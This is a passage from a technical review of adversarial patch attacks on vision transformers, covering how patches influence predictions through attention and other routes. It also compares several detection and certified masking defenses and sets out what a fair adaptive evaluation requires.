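Real layers transform the shifts they receive and may shrink or amplify them. If later layers amplified an early shift tenfold, a weight of 0.025 in a single early layer would be enough. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports such growth for whole-image perturbations, which barely change the tokens in the first three layers and then spread and grow.

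*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows tokens passing ordinary content to one another in a ViT trained to count objects. The experiment used pairs of images, one with two objects and one with the second object missing. Copying that object's token from the first image into the model's run on the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying the corresponding empty token from the second image into the run on the first changed the answer from 2 to 1. Both swaps worked only in early layers. In later layers, the answer no longer depended on the object's own token, presumably because other tokens had already taken in its content.

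If a patch behaves like these objects, masking its token in a late layer won't undo its effect. Some evidence suggests that patches do behave this way. Liu and colleagues found patches that were active in only a few layers, and Lovisotto and colleagues successfully attacked DeiT-B while hardly changing its last attention map. Neither result traces a patch's content through other tokens, so it is plausible that patches relay their content this way, but this has not been directly observed.

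### A prediction averaged over all tokens

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe patches as hijacking attention and corrupting the class token. In a ViT that averages its square tokens instead of using a class token, a patched token can affect the prediction directly through the residual connections, without attention.

This direct route is weak for a single token. Suppose the model applies a linear classifier to the average of 196 tokens. The correct class's lead over a wrong class is then the average of the leads that the individual tokens would give. If no token attends to the patch and the clean tokens favor the correct class by 1 on average, the patched tokens have to favor the wrong class by more than the following amounts:

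| Squares the patch covers | Lead each patched token must give the wrong class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 195 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 9 | 20.8 |
| 64 | 2.1 |

A single token would need an extreme lead, but a patch of 64 squares, the starting size in Cools and colleagues' experiments, would need only about twice the average lead of a clean token. Limiting attention cannot stop a patch that works this way.

How much one token can influence the average also depends on whether the model normalizes before or after averaging. Normalizing each token first prevents any of them from being much longer than the others, whereas a long vector counts for more if the model averages first. In that case, a token ten times as long as the rest, like the outliers Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2, would supply about 5% of the sum instead of 0.5%, provided all the vectors point the same way.

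This case is also derived. The attacks on MLP-Mixer don't test the direct route on its own, because that model also mixes information between squares.

### Deformable attention

In the deformable attention that some object detectors use, the link between a patch's content and the attention it receives is different from the start. A query samples only a few locations, for example four, and one head computes

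$$o_q=\sum_{k=1}^{R}A_{qk}\,v(p_q+\Delta p_{qk}),$$

where *R* is the number of samples, $p_q$ is the query's reference point, $\Delta p_{qk}$ is the offset to sample *k*, and $v(\cdot)$ is the value at that location. The model computes both the offsets and the weights $A_{qk}$ from the query token's own features. It doesn't compare queries with keys, so a patch can't gain attention by moving its key toward the queries. It has to change the features of the tokens that do the sampling.

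A single attention weight is also less informative here. With four samples, an even split gives each a weight of 25%, so a weight that would be unusually high in a ViT-B/16 is normal. The number of queries that sample a location is a better sign that something is drawing them there.

*Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) reports that attacks on conventional ViTs do not transfer to these models. The paper's explanation is that the sampling is sparse and its locations change with the image, which leaves no fixed pattern to exploit.

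The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports that the detector's average precision on COCO images is about 50 without an attack. The conventional attack in the comparison is based mainly on Attention-Fool.

| Attack | Patches evenly spaced | Patches placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attention attack | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| Samples steered toward chosen points | 5.5 | 22.1 |
| Samples steered away from chosen points | 3.2 | 12.7 |
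| Same patches steer samples and mislead the detector | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Separate patches for steering and misleading | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two attacks that only steer the samples don't use the detector's loss, and they steer toward ordinary parts of the image that contain no patch. They still cut precision to between 5.5 and 22.1. A defender who masked the most sampled location would remove harmless content and leave the patch in place. The patches' pixels are unrestricted, so their values may also cause some of the drop in precision.

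When one patch steers attention and another misleads the model, the misleading patch attracts a lot of attention. In one example from the supplement, more and more samples moved to that patch as the optimization went on, while precision fell from 47 to 20 to 0. The coupling therefore still holds for the misleading patch, but the steering patch doesn't have to receive much attention itself. Masking the misleading patch might not be enough, because the queries would still sample the masked area instead of the objects.

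Using separate patches for the two jobs makes little difference on COCO, where both versions leave almost no detection accuracy. It makes more difference on a detector that combines seven camera views. With patches in three of the views and the same number of altered pixels, detection accuracy (1 is perfect) was 0.62 when the same patches did both jobs and 0.24 when separate patches did them.

Alam and colleagues evaluated their attacks on only 40 images, and they built the conventional attack themselves. That attack's failure doesn't mean deformable attention is robust in general. They report that whole-image noise of up to 32/255 left precision at 50, but *Corrupting Attention* nearly disabled another detector with deformable attention using changes of only 8/255.

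### Differential attention

Differential attention computes two sets of attention weights from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other. With *V* for the values, the output is

$$(A_1-\lambda A_2)\,V,$$

where λ is usually a learned number that starts at 0.8. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention to irrelevant content that appears in both maps, so one might expect it to cancel attention to a patch too.

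This design makes "attention received" ambiguous. If a token has weight $a_1$ in the first map and $a_2$ in the second, and the other tokens' mean value is about the same in both, the token contributes roughly

$$(a_1-\lambda a_2)(v'-\bar o).$$

A patched token with a weight of 0.01 in the first map and 0.40 in the second has a net weight of −0.31. With a displacement of 8, it shifts the output by about 2.5, which is more than the worked example requires, but a detector that uses only the first map measures a weight of 1%. A token with weights of 0.40 and 0.50 stands out in both maps but contributes almost nothing to the output. The influence formula still applies, but the defender has to check both maps and the sign of their difference. These effects follow from the design, and no experiment described here tests them with patches.

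*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting one attention map, scaled by λ, from another can amplify small changes. If the gradients of the two maps are equally large and λ is 0.8, the gradient of the difference is 0.2 times as large as either one when they point the same way, but 1.8 times as large when they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues often found opposing gradients, and they argue that training encourages them because the subtraction works best when the two maps respond differently to the same region.

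An experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, compared a four-layer ViT with a four-layer version that used differential attention. The table shows the share of attacks that changed each model's prediction.

| Patch size in pixels | Standard attention (%) | Differential attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 15.0 | 18.3 |
| 4×4 | 40.7 | 45.6 |
| 8×8 | 61.4 | 64.7 |

The differences are only 3 to 5 points. In larger pretrained models, differential attention was more vulnerable to patches on COCO, but the two designs were almost equally vulnerable on ImageNet. Subtracting a second attention map evidently doesn't protect these models from patches, though the evidence that it makes them more vulnerable is limited.

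With perturbations of 1/255 per pixel, attacks on differential attention succeeded less often in deeper models, which Takahashi and colleagues attribute to repeated cancellation. At 4/255 the benefit disappeared. A patch can change its pixels far more than that, so extra depth probably offers little protection against it. Takahashi and colleagues measured how vulnerable the design is but not how much attention the patches receive, so their results don't show whether a successful patch stands out.

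### High attention on other tokens

In July 2026, Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues presented the most direct challenge to defenses that rank tokens by attention. They tested adversarial decoys on ImageNet with several ViT architectures and patch attacks. The decoys shifted the high attention scores to other tokens, while the original patch kept much of its effect on the prediction. They conclude that attention magnitude is fundamentally limited as an indicator of which tokens matter to an attack.

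A defense that ranks tokens by attention can miss the patch because a token's rank depends on every other token's score. If the patched token keeps a weight of 0.25 but another token now receives 0.40, a defense that masks only the top token removes the wrong one. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 then raises the patched token's weight to about 0.42, which strengthens the attack.

The influence formula includes the patched token's attention weight but not its rank, so at a weight of 0.25 and a displacement of 8, the patch contributes a shift of 2 whether it ranks first or second. Because the weights in each row sum to 1, other tokens can receive only so much attention before the patch weakens. If another token received 0.90 in the same row, the patched token could receive at most 0.10, and its shift would fall to 0.8 or less. To keep working, a patch must therefore receive enough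 attention somewhere or act through one of the other routes described above.

The competition is weaker when the ranking combines many receiving tokens and heads. In the example comparing measures of attention, the class token gave one token a weight of 0.90 in one head, but that token's column sum was only 12.7. A token given a weight of just 0.02 by every token in every head would rank far higher, with a column sum of 47, yet it would lower the class token's weight on the first token only from 0.90 to about 0.88.

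The attention map may also fail to show what caused an error when an attack alters the whole image. Zheng and colleagues optimized faint perturbations on a small transformer to cause a wrong prediction and steer the attention map toward a chosen target. The resulting images fooled ViT-B in 79.4% of cases.

A decoy only has to change the order of the attention weights, so it doesn't refute the strict claim that a single adversarial token needs high attention. Refuting that claim would take a patch whose own weight stays ordinary in every layer and head. A defender who flags every weight above 0.20 would still catch the patched token at 0.25, but would also flag the decoy and any object or sink above the threshold. Masking more of the top-ranked tokens might also catch the patch, unless the attacker can raise the attention on more tokens than the defense removes, but it would reduce accuracy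 on clean images further.

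## Defenses that do not depend on high attention

A decoy can push a patch down the attention ranking, so a defender may prefer a method that doesn't rely on that ranking. The defender can look for other traces of an attack, such as unusual values in a token or a change in the model's internal state when a second network repaints the image. Alternatively, the defender can classify the image many times with different parts hidden, so that a patch can't influence every prediction. The second method takes much more computation but assumes less about what a patch looks like.

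### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

*ViTGuard* uses a masked autoencoder, a network that hides a random half of an image's squares and predicts their content from the other half. The autoencoder is trained only on clean images, so it tends to replace adversarial pixels with ordinary ones. Each square has a 50% chance of staying visible, so for patch attacks the autoencoder runs twice and reconstructs the whole image.

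The classifier then processes both the original image and the repainted one. One detector measures the distance between the class token's attention in the two images, computed by rollout, and the other measures the distance between the class token's vectors. The combined defense rejects the image if either distance exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

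Neither detector has to identify the harmful token, so it wouldn't matter which one a decoy made stand out. A patch that barely changed attention could pass the first detector, but it would still have to change the class token. Suppose the wrong class leads by *m* in the attacked image and the right class leads by *m′* after repainting. Because the classifier is linear, its input, the normalized class token, must differ between the two images by at least

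$$\frac{m+m'}{\lVert w_{\text{right}}-w_{\text{wrong}}\rVert},$$

where the vectors *w* are the classifier's weights for the two classes. This minimum doesn't guarantee detection. An attacker can keep *m* small, and errors in repainting move the class token in clean images too. The minimum also holds only at the end of the network, while *ViTGuard* reads the second layer on Tiny-ImageNet.

In the 2024 tests, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool each altered four of the 196 squares. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined detectors caught 99.7% of successful Patch-Fool attacks on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. On a model with 32-pixel squares, they caught only 71.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

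The attention detector did better in some tests and the class-token detector in others. On Tiny-ImageNet with 16-pixel squares, the attention detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against Patch-Fool, compared with 0.78 for the class-token detector. On DeiT, the attention detector had an AUROC of 0.90 and the class-token detector 0.998. The objectives of both patch attacks also reward high attention, so these results are weak evidence about patches that draw little attention.

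Reconstruction takes 2.4 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.2 for the classifier. If the 2.4 milliseconds covers one pass of the autoencoder, checking for patches takes about 5.2 milliseconds, or 26 times as long as classifying the image without a defense.

### A detector trained on attacked images

*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single linear layer to distinguish clean ImageNet images from attacked ones, using features from the output of a ViT's encoder. The defender doesn't have to decide in advance which signs of an attack to look for, but the detector may learn to rely on signs that a different attack wouldn't produce.

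The tests cover five whole-image attacks and a version of Patch-Fool that alters one square patch. This version optimizes only the classification loss, so it does not explicitly optimize the patch to draw attention.

| Model | AUC against Patch-Fool | Lowest AUC over the six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Wu and colleagues claim an AUC above 0.95 for all six attacks. This is true for ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Tiny, but on ViT-B/32 the AUC is not above 0.95 for two of the attacks, including Patch-Fool.

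More seriously, the method isolates the adversarial part of the features by subtracting the clean image's features from those of the attacked image. Wu and colleagues concede that this often isn't possible. A deployed system has only the image it receives, so if the reported scores depend on the subtraction, they overstate how well the detector could work in practice. The detector also transfers poorly between models. Its one advantage over reconstruction is that its single linear layer adds almost no computation.

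### Unusual token statistics

STRAP-ViT, the defense by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, inspects tokens before the first layer, when each one still holds the content of a single square. It turns the numbers in a token into probabilities *p* with a softmax and compares them with *q*, the average for the same position in clean images. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q),$$

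where *H* is the entropy. A token's score is the square root of this number. With just two entries, *p* = (0.9, 0.1) and *q* = (0.5, 0.5) give a divergence of 0.10 and a score of 0.32. The score is 0 if the distributions match and can't exceed 0.83.

The defense selects the *K* tokens with the highest scores and puts each through a random sequence of one to three operations. The possible operations are limiting the token's length, shrinking it toward a fixed point and applying a softmax. These operations also destroy useful content, so *K* is only 2, 4 or 8. The defense's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens and their dimension, so it needs much less computation than the ViT's own layers.

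The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16. The LaVAN attack places patches away from the main object, GDPA is a generative attack, and RP2 here uses several patches at once.

| Attack | No defense (%) | STRAP-ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Adversarial Patch, 40×40 pixels | 3.6 | 78.8 |
| LaVAN, 50×50 | 0.3 | 78.5 |
| GDPA, 50×50 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| RP2, five patches of 25×25 | 3.1 | 73.4 |

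Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that accuracy stays within 2 to 3 points of the clean baseline, but the gaps in the last two rows are 4.4 and 7.1 points.

Some of the published numbers can't be right. One top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) is 100.3%. The RP2 results for two, three and four patches are identical to the GDPA results for the three patch sizes, so only the five-patch row is independent evidence on multiple patches.

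It is also unclear how much of a patch the defense has to transform. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recommend covering at least half, but they set *K* to 4 in the test with two 40×40 patches. Four tokens cover 1,024 pixels, so they can include at most 32% of the patches' 3,200 pixels. Either the defense transformed more than four tokens or it works with less coverage than they recommend.

A decoy that only attracts attention wouldn't affect this ranking, because the scores don't use attention. But a decoy with even stranger statistics than the harmful patch could take some of the *K* places.

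### Filtering and voting

A defender can also process the whole image without locating the patch. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) smooths the image with a median filter, then classifies many partial views of it and combines the predictions by voting.

The voting method is an older one called derandomized smoothing. The model classifies the image many times, each time from only a narrow strip or a small block, and each result counts as one vote. If the strips are *s* pixels wide, a patch of width *m* touches at most *m* + *s* − 1 of them. Each vote that switches from the right class to a wrong one reduces the lead by 2, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 2(*m* + *s* − 1) votes. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, the patch touches 50 of 224 strips, so the right class needs a lead of more than 100 votes to be safe.

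For each pixel, the filter computes a weighted median color over the surrounding 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 windows, giving more weight to pixels that are nearby, similar in color or highly attended. It then averages the three medians, giving more weight to those that fit their windows best.

The comparison is with Smoothed-ViT, which votes without filtering. Khanal and colleagues used LaVAN patches, each covering the stated share of an ImageNet image.

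| Patches | Filtered-ViT, robust (%) | Filtered-ViT, clean (%) | Smoothed-ViT, robust (%) | Smoothed-ViT, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2 | 85.1 | 43.8 | 77.8 |
| Two of 1% | 51.9 | 84.2 | 42.5 | 76.6 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3 | 79.8 | 31.2 | 63.3 |
| One of 4% | 36.7 | 67.5 | 35.3 | 64.7 |

Filtering seems to help most with four patches. But Khanal and colleagues don't explain why accuracy on clean images falls from 85.1% to 67.5%. Clean images contain no patches, so accuracy on them shouldn't depend on the patches used in another test.

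The filter probably can't remove these patches by itself. A patch covering 1% of a 224×224 image is about 22 pixels wide. For over half of its pixels, even the 7×7 window contains only patch pixels, so the median is still a patch color. The filter may smooth away the fine pattern that makes the patch effective, but a patch optimized to survive smoothing could still work.

*Filtered-ViT* isn't fully independent of attention either. In the ablation of the filter's components, removing the attention weights lowers robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%. These weights also favor highly attended pixels, so a patch that attracts attention would count more in the median. A patch can also change attention across the image, and with it how the filter treats distant pixels. The voting guarantee assumes that the patch affects only the strips it touches, so it no longer applies to the complete system.

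The four patches were always in the corners, which may have made them easier to resist. The two left patches touch the same vertical strips, as do the two right patches, so all four affect no more strips than the top two alone. If the patches were in four separate columns, they could touch up to 160 of the 224 strips in the example above, enough to outvote the rest.

Khanal and colleagues ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card but don't report how long it takes to process an image. Voting probably takes most of the computation, because it needs up to 224 partial classifications when using strips.

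### Masking every possible location

Hiding every place where the patch could be requires no assumption about its appearance. Huang, Ma and Li (2023), in *PatchCensor*, describe this approach for ViTs, which they had first presented in 2021 under the name PatchVeto. The defender has to fix only a maximum patch size. The defense then works as follows:

1. Find how many squares a patch of that size can touch. On a 16-pixel grid, a 32×32 patch touches at most 3×3.
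2. Slide a mask of 3×3 squares over the 14×14 grid one square at a time, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 positions.
3. Classify the image once without a mask and once for each position. During a masked run, no token can attend to the masked tokens in any layer.
4. Accept the prediction if all 145 runs agree, and otherwise issue a warning.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let *x* be a clean image for which the model predicts the correct class *y* under every mask, and let *x′* be the same image with a patch. At least one mask *c* covers every square the patch touches. Under that mask the patch can't influence the class token, so

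$$f_c(x')=f_c(x)=y.$$

The defense accepts *x′* only if all runs agree. One run predicts the correct label *y*, so an attacker can trigger a warning but can't get a wrong answer accepted.

The proof holds regardless of how much attention the patch receives, how large its value vectors are, or what the attacker knows. But it requires that masked tokens have no other route to the prediction, so a model that averages all its square tokens would have to leave out the masked ones.

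The guarantee is weaker for a clean image that the model misclassifies under some mask. An accepted answer is then the model's prediction with the patched region hidden, which could be wrong.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 with 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet, without additional training. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds.

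| Largest patch (pixels) | Share of image | Model runs | Clean images accepted (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.5% | 170 | 80.3 | 72.0 |
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 145 | 73.5 | 67.2 |
| 64×64 | 8.2% | 101 | 60.4 | 56.4 |
| 112×112 | 25% | 50 | 39.1 | 37.1 |

Larger masks need fewer runs because they have fewer possible positions, but they also hide more of the image, so the runs agree less often. On a dataset of traffic signs, which fill most of the picture, certified accuracy for 2% patches was only 40.9% without fine-tuning.

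False alarms are the main drawback. When set to protect against 32×32 patches, the defense rejects 26.5% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 carried a patch, more than 99% of the rejected images would be clean. The method therefore suits systems with a fallback, such as a driver who can take over.

Larger squares reduce the amount of computation. A ViT with 32-pixel squares has a 7×7 grid, so a 32×32 patch needs 36 masks instead of 144. Huang and colleagues found similar certified accuracy with both square sizes, although they tested this on only 1,000 images.

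The limit on patch size is strict because a patch 34 pixels wide can touch four squares in a row, so a 3×3 mask may leave part of it visible. The guarantee also covers only one patch, so it excludes the decoy attack, which uses two, unless both fit under the same mask. Covering any two 32×32 patches would take 10,296 pairs of mask positions, each pair hiding up to 18 squares.

Certified methods that recover the right label instead of issuing a warning need no fallback, but in the 2023 comparison they reached a certified accuracy of only 14 to 23% on ImageNet with 2% patches. Many of them classify from small pieces of the image, while each masked run in PatchCensor still uses most of it.

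### What a fair test has to include

A defense without a proof of robustness is only as credible as the attacks used to test it. An adaptive test optimizes the patch against the complete defense, including any detector, filter or vote. If the defense can reject images, the attack succeeds only when the defense accepts the image and the prediction is wrong.

Some steps can make a weak defense look strong because they disrupt the attacker's optimization. STRAP-ViT, for example, selects the *K* highest-scoring tokens. A small change to a pixel usually leaves that selection unchanged, so the gradient through the selection step is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to avoid selection. A successful patch may still exist. Evaluators therefore optimize the attack using a smooth approximation of the step, then measure the attack's success against the original defense. They should also try an attack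 that doesn't use gradients.

Randomness causes a similar problem. If the defense draws a new mask or transformation each time, a gradient from one draw may be useless for the next, so the test has to average over many draws. STRAP-ViT's three operations can form only 15 sequences, though their settings can vary too. The result should also account for how many attempts an attacker gets. If a random defense stops an attack 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

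| Defense | Adaptive test in the paper | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ViTGuard | Whole-image attack on both detectors, no patch | 24.3% of attacks succeed on CIFAR-100, 11.6% on Tiny-ImageNet |
| PROTEGO | None | None |
| STRAP-ViT | Patch optimized against the detector and the transformations | Accuracy at most 15% below the clean baseline |
| Filtered-ViT | None | None |
| PatchCensor | Proof instead of a test | At least 67.2% of images protected against one 32×32 patch |

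Wu and colleagues claim that PROTEGO withstands adaptive attacks but report no experiment to support this. A linear detector has a simple gradient, so such a test would be easy to run.

ViTGuard's test appears to have used a poorly optimized adaptive attack. With no defense in place, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images, while the ordinary version fooled it on nearly all of them. The adaptive attack's extra terms evidently made it less effective at causing errors, much as the plain sum did in Patch-Fool.

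At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the ordinary attack evaded ViTGuard in about 13% of cases on Tiny-ImageNet with 16-pixel squares, slightly more than the adaptive attack's 11.6%. An attacker who knows the defense can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse suggests that its optimization failed. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to random masking but doesn't describe averaging over masks, so the defense may be weaker than it appears in this test.

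Chattopadhyay and colleagues come closest to the right test, with an adaptive patch that has to keep its divergence below the highest value in the clean image and remain effective under all three operations. They report a loss of up to 15% in one sentence, without a table or the number of optimization steps or random draws. Even so, this loss is several times the 2 to 3 points they emphasize, and it is the more relevant figure for anyone facing an informed attacker.

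Two checks that take little compute can reveal that an attack's optimization has failed. Running more steps should make the attack stronger or leave it unchanged, and a patch that covers the whole image should almost always succeed. Evaluators should also vary where the patches go, which *Filtered-ViT* did not do in its corner tests.

Certified results also can't be compared directly with empirical ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list STRAP-ViT at 78.8% and PatchCleanser, a certified masking defense that recovers the label, at 62.1%. STRAP-ViT's figure is its accuracy under one attack with 40×40 patches, while PatchCleanser's appears to be a guaranteed minimum accuracy against every 32×32 patch. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't show that STRAP-ViT is more robust.
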